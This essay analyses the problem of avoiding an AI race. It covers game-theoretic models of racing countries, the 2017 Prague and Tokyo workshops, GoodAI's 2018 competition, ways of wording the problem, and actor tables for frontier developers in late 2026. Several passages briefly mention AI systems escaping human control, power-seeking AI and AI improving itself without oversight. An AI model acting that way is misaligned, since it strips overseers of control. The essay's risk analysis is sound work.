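# Avoiding an AI race: defining the problem, identifying the actors and mapping the scenarios

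## What an AI race is and how the task of avoiding one was set

An AI race is a competition to be the first to build very powerful artificial intelligence, in which each competitor's speed depends on what it believes about its rivals. Most accounts put the finish line at artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Others put it at superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. The competitors are companies and research groups, some of them backed by governments. In some accounts, governments also compete directly.

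Competition over technology is ordinary and often useful, but it becomes a dangerous race when competitors accept more risk than they would without rivals. This can happen even when none of them is naturally reckless. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who wrote up a 2017 workshop on the subject for the Prague AI company GoodAI, pointed out that one developer may hurry to help humanity sooner, another to dominate a market and a third to cut costs, and that all of them may end up in the same race.

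### Why competition to build AGI might be dangerous

The first developer to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could gain a lot. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, lists influence over standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage as plausible gains. Being the first to sell a product is often an advantage, but rivals usually catch up. They might not with AGI, because if the first system can improve itself, its owner's lead (how far it is ahead of the next developer, usually given in months) could widen faster than anyone behind could close it. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the Precipice*, expected such exponential growth and therefore feared a winner-takes-all race, in which the first to finish gains nearly all the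 benefit.

That forecast may be wrong, but believing it is enough to start a race. A company that thinks second place is worthless will hurry even if it is mistaken, and its rivals will see it hurrying. Elon Musk made a similar point about business in 2017, saying that if a competitor races and you don't, "they will crush you" (quoted in Conn, 2017, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*).

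Safety work takes time and computing power. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a developer's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20% and paused some of its most advanced training, while Anthropic saw no need to pause, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two figures measure different things, but in either case a developer that skipped the work could use that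 compute to get ahead.

The harm from a failure, on the other hand, does not stay with the developer that caused it. If an AI system escapes human control, or someone uses it to make a weapon of mass destruction, the rivals suffer along with everybody else. Writers on the subject measure this danger as a hazard: the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Gan's example is a hazard of 1% a month lasting a year. The monthly hazards add up to 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe at some point in the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. (It comes out a little under 12% because a catastrophe in March leaves no April in which to have another.)

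A developer that speeds up raises a hazard that everyone faces, but it counts only its own losses. In Gan's model, each of three equal labs treats a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the monthly hazard as if it were 0.1, while keeping the whole benefit of arriving sooner. This calculation leaves out people outside the industry. In moral terms, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn, cutting corners on safety means placing a private good above the public good. Even a selfish developer has some reason to be careful, though. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume two firms that care only about profit and a disaster that would permanently end the profits of both. Whether the fear of that disaster is strong enough to slow them depends on the model's parameters.

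### Two players and two choices

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The central idea of game theory is the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

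Abraham and colleagues built a game of this sort for two countries. Each country either holds back, developing at an ordinary pace with ordinary care, or races, moving people and money away from reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one reaches AGI first. That country receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the country that holds back has a chance x of being first, where x is less than a half. If either races, both lose an amount c, which represents the added danger of catastrophe.

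The RAND paper leaves the values open, so this example sets A at 10, B at 2 and x at one quarter for illustration. If both countries hold back, each can expect 6, halfway between 10 and 2. A country that races alone expects 8 before the cost (three chances in four of 10, one in four of 2), and its rival expects 4. If both race, each again expects 6 before the cost, because neither has gained on the other and the race has only added danger. The payoffs below are for the first country and then the second, once with a small shared cost and once with a larger one.

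| What the two countries do | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| First races, second holds back | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| First holds back, second races | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Both race | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

When the cost is 1 and the second country holds back, the first gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If the second races, the first gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. The first does better by racing in both cases, and so does the second, so both race and get 5 each when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. Promises are of little use here, because each side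 does best by breaking its promise while the other side keeps its own.

A cost of 3 leaves the choices the same but changes the game. If the second country holds back, the first now gets 6 by holding back and only 5 by racing. If the second races, the first gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. So each will hold back if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race. There are two equilibria, one where both hold back and get 6 each, and one where both race and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. A credible promise helps a great deal here because neither country wants to cheat a partner it trusts, but they may fail to trust each other.

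A country that races while the other holds back expects an extra payoff, before the cost, of (½ − x)(A − B), which is ¼ × 8 = 2 with these numbers. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if c is below this threshold and a coordination problem if c is above it. Narrowing the gap between first and second prize, or making racing less likely to win, moves the game toward the safer coordination problem. So does a shared conviction that the danger is greater than people had thought.

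The word "shared" matters there, because Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks. Without that assumption, one unworried government is enough to make both race. If one government puts the cost at 1 and the other puts it at 3, the first will race whatever the other does. The second, if it knows this, will race as well, since it prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1.

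The game also depends heavily on a second assumption, that the danger is no greater with two racers than with one. This is why joining a race already under way always leaves a country better off than holding back. Suppose instead that a second racer doubled the danger. If the danger from one racer were set at 3, a country that joined in would get 0, against 1 for holding back, and holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. If it were set at 1, the dilemma would remain. How the danger adds up across developers can therefore matter as much as how large it is, and nobody has measured either.

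### Where the task came from

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, had already modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each with a reason to skimp on precautions to finish first. In their model, more teams or more enmity between them could increase the danger. The organisers of the 2017 workshops listed this paper first in their references and reused the word "precipice" in a title of their own.

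The task acquired a name in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers had compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage AI beforehand and tried to reduce it to a set of principles. The process produced twenty-three. The fifth of the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), headed "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It is directed only at cutting corners on safety, not at competition itself. A separate principle, the eighteenth, covers an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth principle has no provision for checking or enforcement, and Susan Craw, a professor of AI,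 told Conn that policing it would be difficult except through people accepting it. Such acceptance can be enough in a coordination problem but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

Four months later, on 29 May 2017, the AI Roadmap Institute hosted six people at GoodAI's head office in Prague. GoodAI had founded the institute to collect and compare plans for reaching human-level AI. The group set out to scope the problem, define the actors (the people or bodies whose decisions can change the course of the race) and visualise possible scenarios using example roadmaps. Four of the six worked for GoodAI, which was itself trying to build AGI, so the exercise was partly one competitor's view of the field. They concentrated on the period before anyone has AGI because they preferred prevention to cure. Working through each actor's dilemmas, they often found that cooperation could spread safety measures and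 ease the race. With Armstrong's paper in mind, Afanasjeva and colleagues also warned that some forms of cooperation might seem intuitive but make development less safe. They called the effort "step 0".

The second workshop, held in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, had fourteen participants, including researchers from Cambridge, the University of Tokyo and Peking University. Besides the neglect of safety, they identified another harm, that a select few might keep the benefits of the technology for themselves. This second harm can occur without the first, since a single careful developer with no rivals would have little reason to cut corners but every opportunity to keep the proceeds. Participants also discussed the arguments for racing, namely that competition concentrates effort and brings out the best solutions, while too much compromise may produce a result that nobody wanted. After the workshop,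 Rosa and colleagues proposed guiding or managing the race instead of avoiding it, and promised to find a better title for the public competition they were planning.

That competition opened on 18 January 2018 as "Solving the AI Race", a round of GoodAI's General AI Challenge, and closed on 18 May. By the count in Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, 194 people from 41 countries registered and the organisers received 59 entries. The judges, of whom Marek Rosa, GoodAI's chief executive, was one, scored them on five criteria:

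- impact, or how far the idea could raise the chances of a good future for humanity
- feasibility
- acceptance, or how likely the actors involved were to agree to it
- integrity, or how ethical it was, ideally without putting any actor at a disadvantage
- novelty

Three top entries won $3,000 each and three runners-up $2,000 each. This $15,000 was part of the $5 million that GoodAI had set aside for the whole Challenge.

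GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* lists six winning entries, most of which fall into roughly two groups. Three offered ways to classify or analyse the problem: Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified global solutions to AI safety, David Klimek drew up a framework for managing the risks, and Ehrik Aldana wrote a theory of when states will coordinate. Two focused on the people building AI. Gordon Worley argued for self-regulation, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho argued for a guild of AI engineers. Kesavan Athimoolam won the remaining prize for a paper on mitigating the problems of the race. The judges concluded that none of the 59 entries was a complete and robust solution.

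Aldana's *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018) is the entry that stays closest to the game theory. It sorts the possible contests between the United States and China into four games. Two are the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination problem, which Aldana calls by its older name, stag hunt. In the third, chicken, mutual racing is the worst result for both sides, so each would give way if it expected the other to race. In the fourth, deadlock, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so neither would gain from an agreement to hold back. Aldana advises finding out which game is being played before choosing a policy and, if the game is a bad one, changing the payoffs, for instance by persuading leaders that the harm could be catastrophic.

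It is hard to tell which game a race is. In Aldana's example of a stag hunt, with the benefit of AI set at 7 and the harm at 17, each side does better to cooperate even when the other defects, because every defector adds to the expected harm. That makes it a safer game than a stag hunt, and the same game that results from the RAND numbers when a second racer doubles the cost. Aldana also concedes that governments could hardly put numbers on their beliefs about AI's benefit and harm.

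In 2017 the working assumption in Tokyo was that companies were competing over narrow AI, systems good at particular tasks, and that a winner-takes-all race to AGI was perhaps fifteen years away. By late 2026 the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, use AI for much of their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, describes AI systems as increasingly building their own successors. EconoTimes reported that in one July week, AI-driven work used about 12% of the company's research compute, while safety used 6%. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that capabilities could outrun human understanding and control, and that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Several heads of leading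 companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have since called for a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

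## How to word the problem

The Prague and Tokyo workshops took place less than five months apart but produced different questions. In Prague, Afanasjeva and colleagues asked how to keep research on general AI from becoming a race in which competitors neglect safety to deploy powerful but unsafe systems sooner. The Tokyo group, whose discussion Rosa and colleagues wrote up, kept the question's form but changed most of its content.

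| | Prague, May 2017 | Tokyo, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | General AI | AI, including powerful specialised systems |
| Competitors | Researchers, developers and companies | The same, plus governments and other stakeholders |
| Harm | Neglect of safety | Neglect of safety, broken agreements, benefits that reach only a select few |
| Aim | Avoid the race | "Avoid" in the question, "guide" or "manage" in the discussion |

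The wider question adds governments, which can sign treaties, pass laws and start wars. It also adds broken agreements, to cover competitors who promise to be careful and then go back on it. Including benefits that reach only a few changes what counts as success, because a full answer to the Prague question could leave that harm in place. The wider question is also harder to answer. GoodAI used the Tokyo list of harms for its 2018 competition, in which the judges found no complete solution.

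Anyone wording the problem has to decide what the prize is, which harms matter, what the aim is, which period to cover and whose viewpoint to take. Each decision affects which actors and scenarios are included.

### The prize

People disagree about what the first developer of very powerful AI would win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three schools. On the dominance view, whoever first builds superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in weapons and industry large enough to disarm every rival with little effort or loss. On the extinction view, nobody wins, because people lose control of the superintelligence no matter who builds it. On the replacement view, AI takes over much of the work people do now but does not overturn the balance of power between states.

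The belief in a decisive advantage depends on AI doing AI research. Suppose two developers' systems double in ability every year and one developer is six months ahead. Its system is then about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. Now suppose that beyond a certain level AI takes over the research and ability doubles every month. The lead is still six months, but the leader's system now doubles six times before its rival's reaches that level. The leader's system is then 64 times as capable, and the ratio stays at 64 for as long as both keep doubling every month.

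If the gains are steady instead of compounding, the leader's relative advantage shrinks over time. For example, if each developer that passes the threshold adds as much ability every month as it had at the threshold, the leader's system might be seven times as capable as its rival's when the rival crosses, but it would be only 11% more capable four and a half years later.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) expect something more like the second pattern. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would hold back even a system that could improve itself. They also think discoveries leak too fast for a lead to last. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek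 released a reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, which they attribute to factories, capital and craft knowledge that rivals cannot easily copy.

Most of their examples of leaks, however, involve systems that a company had published or sold. A developer that kept its best system for its own research would give rivals much less to copy, though spies might still steal it.

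A problem statement that names AGI or superintelligence as the prize keeps the list of actors short, but it leaves out competition over lesser systems, such as military ones, that could do serious harm without being general. It may also misdescribe some of the competitors. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars in pursuit of AGI, but Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes China as competing in several contests at once. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, lists efficiency, adoption and physical integration among them. Naming a series of smaller advantages as the prize would cover all of this, but it would also cover most of the software industry.

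It is better for the problem statement not to say whether the winner takes all. The Tokyo participants contrasted a developer years ahead of everyone with a contest like the early space race, in which the United States and the Soviet Union kept pace with each other. A statement that assumes the winner takes all excludes the second kind of contest before anyone has examined it. It is safer to treat the size of the prize as something each actor has beliefs about, because those beliefs determine how fast the actor moves.

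### The harm

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China: being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control of AI.

At most one country can win such a race, and it may not be the one that started it. Unlike the other two dangers, this one threatens only one side. Washington would fear being overtaken, but Beijing might welcome overtaking it, so a problem statement built around this danger cannot serve both countries.

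An AI race could lead to war in several ways. It speeds up the automation of weapons and leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country that is losing ground might let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe that they would win a war. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon might attack before that happened.

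Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that last step. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to go to war over it. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But an unjustified fear can still start a war, and the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Officials who don't believe in superintelligence also won't prepare to keep control of it.

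Unlike earlier arms races, an AI race carries the risk of losing control of the technology itself. Racing leaves less time for alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. It also draws money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and tempts programmers to loosen restraints. The least cautious competitor may determine the outcome for everyone. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Since no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, each has a reason to share its safety methods with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

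The three dangers leave out concentration of power, although Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. There is some evidence that concentration of power deserves separate treatment. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the following five years, listing competitive dynamics and power centralisation separately. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6% if nobody took new precautions. With practical precautions, that chance fell to 10% or less, while the chance for power centralisation stayed above 10%.

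These numbers summarise opinions, and the threshold for a catastrophe was loose: either a loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths would count. Still, the comparison suggests that a measure that curbs a race may do little about who ends up with the power. Some measures would concentrate power further. For example, merging all the developers into one project would end the race between them but create a monopoly.

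### The aim

The Tokyo participants preferred to guide the race rather than avoid it. They saw benefits in competition and dangers in too much compromise, and they argued that avoiding competition seems unnatural because it occurs in almost every area of life. They also worried that alarm in the press would lead to needlessly strict regulation. Developers who found the rules unacceptable might ignore them and risk the penalties, much as bans on alcohol and gambling have driven both underground.

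These are good reasons to keep ordinary competition, in which a bad product mostly hurts the company that made it. They are weaker when a failed product can hurt everyone and there may be no chance to learn from the failure and try again. Guidance, like a promise, is also of little use in a prisoner's dilemma. The warning about rules that nobody follows still holds, and it applies to a ban as much as to a code of conduct.

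The two workshops' aims were closer than their verbs suggest. The Prague group wanted to avoid a race in which safety is neglected, not necessarily competition itself. The Tokyo group hoped for a future in which it is all right to come second, which would leave little reason to run a dangerous race.

Slowing the race is another aim, and some people oppose it for reasons of safety as well as profit. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states are likely to misjudge one another. Getting through that period faster might therefore be more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition invites disaster. Kreps's argument applies to war by miscalculation but not to loss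 of control, because a shorter period leaves less time to prepare for that risk.

The remaining aim is to win safely. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra safety work at the critical moment. Anthropic, itself a competitor, has argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes too much: that China would not attack first, that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it with bearable losses, and that an American government with a lead would choose to use it for safety. A lead of a few weeks would also leave time for very little safety work.

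Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. A problem statement that does not distinguish between these goals makes racing look like the only alternative to decline.

In the most open wording, the aim is to remove the extra risk that rivalry creates. Guiding, slowing and stopping are then all possible answers, and so is winning safely, if its supporters can show that it would lower the risk.

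### The period

The Prague group's focus on the years before AGI leaves out the problems that would arise afterwards. Rosa and colleagues asked what would make the winner honour earlier agreements or share the benefits, and how to stop the first developers of AGI from becoming a target. Setting these questions aside is a drawback, because competitors' expectations about what will happen after AGI make them hurry before it. A company that trusted the winner to share would have less reason to fear coming second.

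AGI is also an awkward boundary, since people may not agree on when they have crossed it. The 2023 survey of 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Rendall and colleagues note that many now expect AGI within a decade and that a few writers think it has already arrived. A better boundary is an event that would show up in a company's own records, such as the first time an AI system does most of the company's AI research without help.

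The Prague group suggested using probabilities to plan for an uncertain date. Their example gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving within 15 years and a 75% chance of arriving between 15 and 400 years from then. The 75% is a weaker argument for patience than it looks, because it covers 385 years. If the chances are spread evenly within each period, general AI has about a 1.7% chance of arriving in any one of the first 15 years and about a 0.2% chance in any one of the later years, so arrival is more than eight times as likely in a given early year as in a given later one.

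It makes sense to start with measures that are useful whether AGI arrives soon or late. Afanasjeva and colleagues had in mind work on practical problems such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), which developers need to solve for today's systems anyway. They also worried that if people warn of AGI too often and too early, developers, researchers and investors might stop trusting one another's forecasts and might ignore a true warning about a reckless developer.

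### The viewpoint

The same event can look like a solution to one actor and a provocation to another. An American official may see limits on chip sales to China as a way to gain time for safety, while a Chinese official may see them as an attack on the country's development and conclude that it must hurry. Afanasjeva and colleagues therefore advised mapping the problem from several viewpoints, which can reveal risks that are not visible from only one.

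The people who write problem statements tend to be competitors or their advisers. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility for acting to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. The Tokyo participants also wanted to count future generations as stakeholders, although nobody can consult them.

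The Tokyo group also proposed using the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment from political philosophy. Everyone involved in building transformative AI imagines that someone else will finish first, or that they have no part in it at all, and then says what rules they would want. A developer that expects to win may find this hard to take seriously, but the group replied that even such a developer may come second.

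### Whether to call it a race

Some researchers object to the word "race". *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of both race talk and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. It also looks for other ways to describe the rush to powerful AI that might encourage collaboration. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) goes further, claiming in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

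Arbel and Tokson explain how such a story could come true. A government that believes it is in a race invests faster, and its rival takes the investment as a sign of hostile intent and responds. The first government then treats the response as proof that it was right. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own defence look like threats to another, and both end up less secure. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar view from contributors to a set of Cambridge essays, who think the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can make itself come true.

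Race talk can also weaken the people arguing for caution on the other side. In the first line of its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government declares that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for a conference when the plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said this line made things very hard for people in China advocating safety guardrails.

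Some of those who spread the story gain from it. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls it "Regulation Sacrifice" when officials and companies use such national-security arguments against rules on AI. People who gain from a claim may still be telling the truth, so their motive is only a reason to check it.

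Denying real competition is also misleading. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledges some of it. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke write that the race to AGI continues, but among US companies, and that competition and rivalry between the US and China are "inevitable for now". He has also accepted, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI might at some point give its leader a lasting global advantage. The 2018 paper had already noted that the rhetoric reflects real shifts in strategy, as companies compete for scarce researchers and China announces national goals.

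A problem statement that leaves out the word "race" may also leave out the pressure the word describes. Every shortcut then looks like one company's lapse, which better management could fix, when the company may have taken it because a rival was close behind. And even if the race begins as a story, it becomes real once a government speeds up in response, no matter who started the story.

### A test for a race

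Much of this argument is about who is racing whom, and three questions help to settle that. They need asking of each actor separately.

1. Does it know of a rival, or believe that there is one?
2. Does it change its speed in response to what it thinks the rival is doing?
3. Does it give up safety to do so?

An actor is in an AI race if the answer to the first two questions is yes, and the race is dangerous if the answer to all three is yes. Asking about each actor separately matters because a race can be one-sided, with one country racing while the other is only developing its industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim about China amounts to answering "no" to the second question for China, and it could be true even if the United States is racing.

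DeepSeek's R1 is a useful example. DeepSeek knew of its rival because OpenAI had released o1 to the public. Arbel and Tokson report that competitors redirected their work once o1 had confirmed that the approach could succeed, and R1 followed within four months. This is fair evidence that DeepSeek responded to o1, though some of the work may have begun earlier. Their account gives no evidence that DeepSeek shortened a safety test. So DeepSeek was probably in a race, but whether it was a dangerous one remains open. To find out, one could compare the safety tests DeepSeek had planned before September 2024 with those it ran.

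The third question is the hardest because answering it requires knowing what a developer would have done without rivals. It may have neglected safety anyway, to save money or because its managers think the danger is imaginary. The best available evidence is timing, such as when a developer cuts testing soon after a competitor's announcement or drops a planned delay when its lead shrinks.

### Three statements compared

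A vague statement of the problem might be "How can humanity avoid an AI arms race?" A narrow one might be "How can OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoid shortening their safety tests before one of them builds AGI?"

A usable wording of the problem is: "How can frontier developers and governments keep rivalry from increasing the risk anyone takes of losing control of AI or starting a war? 'Anyone' includes people who have copied or stolen a model. The question covers the period from now until two years after an AI system first does most AI research unaided. An answer doesn't count if it leaves one company or state in command of everyone else."

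| Statement | Actors it covers | Scenarios it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Everyone from chatbot start-ups to armies | Any competition over AI, harmful or not |
| Narrow | Three American companies | One company cuts its tests under pressure from the other two |
| Usable | Frontier developers in any country, the governments that could direct or restrain them, and rogue actors | Races between companies or states, one-sided races, a stolen model, a preventive attack, and a monopoly as a failed solution |

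The vague statement gives no way to tell whether anyone has solved the problem. The narrow one makes that possible, and it might suit a regulator with power over only those three companies. But even a perfect answer to it would help little if a Chinese developer overtook all three, or if a government took over one of them and ordered it to hurry.

The usable statement doesn't specify the size of the prize, so people who disagree about whether the race is winner-takes-all can still work on it together. It doesn't favor any competitor. It deliberately excludes some issues, including job losses, most uses of AI in weapons and the fair sharing of income. Someone who mainly shares the Tokyo group's worry about benefits would need a second question.

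Some faults are easy to spot in a draft:

- The question contains its own answer, as in "How can America win the AI race safely?"
- It speaks of what "we" should do without saying who "we" are.
- Nobody can name an actor or a kind of competition that it excludes.
- It treats a disputed forecast, such as winner-takes-all or a date for AGI, as a fact.
- It names one harm and would accept a remedy that makes another harm worse.
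- It takes a rival's intentions for granted where it should ask for evidence of them.
- The period ends with an event that the competitors could argue about for years.
- An official in a rival country could not read it aloud at home without seeming to concede defeat.

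## Which companies and research groups to include

A company or research group belongs in the analysis if it could make a decision that would change who leads, how fast the leader moves or how safe the resulting AI is. The easiest way to apply this rule is to name the decision. Nvidia belongs because it designs most of the chips that developers train AI on and could choose which customers get its newest ones first. A bank that uses AI to answer customers' letters doesn't belong, because changing its supplier would barely affect the race.

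The decision also has to make a difference after others have reacted to it. If one investor refuses to fund a developer and another provides the money the next day, the refusal has changed nothing. The same refusal might matter a great deal when funding is scarce.

This rule leaves out people who have a lot at stake but no way to act. Future generations, whom the Tokyo participants wanted to count as stakeholders, belong in the description of the harm rather than the list of actors.

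### One row in full

Rosa and colleagues report that participants at the Tokyo workshop examined each main actor's motives, means of influence and reasons to cooperate. An actor table for a race also has to cover what competitors know about one another, so it should have six fields: the actor's aims, its resources, its distance from the lead, what it knows about its rivals, what it can do to them, and who can stop it.

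Anthropic makes a good first row. On 3 December 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on an index that Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used to compare models over time. For the company's spending there is Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for the research group Epoch AI, and for its revenue Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

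The knowledge field changed in the two weeks before that. Developers usually keep their pretraining loss secret. This number measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before the second stage teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its figures going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki admits that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer replied with that company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

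| Field | Anthropic in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aims | To sell AI, above all to businesses; to keep democracies ahead; to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight |
| Resources | Nearly $10 billion spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, by You's figures; revenue of more than $65 billion a year, according to Cloutier and colleagues |
| Distance from the lead | First among public models; also has three unreleased models, of which the latest, from November, is well ahead of Fable 5.2 |
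| What it knows of rivals | OpenAI's pretraining loss, including that of an unreleased November model; much less about OpenAI's second stage of training or anyone else's private models |
| What it can do to them | Release a better model, hire their researchers, refuse them access to Claude, lobby for laws that bind them, share safety methods |
| Who can stop it | Governments, the suppliers of its chips and data centres, its board, and its staff if enough of them refused to work |

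The third and fourth fields should be read together. Anthropic is ahead in public, but it can't see most of what its rivals have in private, so it may not know whether its true lead is three months or nothing. A company that is unsure of its lead has a reason to hurry that a company sure of a long lead would not have.

The first field, a company's stated aims, is the least reliable because such statements are partly advertising. Where they conflict with the company's spending, the spending is better evidence. Anthropic's compute bill was $433 million in 2023 and is now close to $40 billion a year, which suggests that the company is trying to stay in front rather than being content to follow.

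### The other large developers

OpenAI and Google each need a separate row. One Chinese commentary, 虎嗅's *不要恨达里奥，那会影响你的判断力* (2026), puts OpenAI's computing power about 35% above Anthropic's, yet describes Anthropic as passing it in sales to businesses and then in total revenue during 2026. Ranking these two companies by chips alone would therefore put them in the wrong order. Google differs from both in the last field. Its investors and suppliers have less hold over it because it designs its own AI chips and can pay for research with advertising revenue.

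Most of the developers just behind them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu among these developers. OpenAI also released an open-weight model in August 2025, so the same company can offer both open-weight and closed models.

Raschka measured how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. For each major open-weight model, he calculated the time between the first day a public proprietary model matched its score and the day its weights became public.

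| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

These figures slightly understate how far behind the followers are, because the gap is smallest on the day of release. It then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. By this measure, Chinese developers lead American ones in open weights by nearly three months.

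Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure using a different method, comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. In September, closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. Closed models had been doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so this gap of 0.8 doublings puts open models about 4.4 months behind. Open models had been doubling theirs every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

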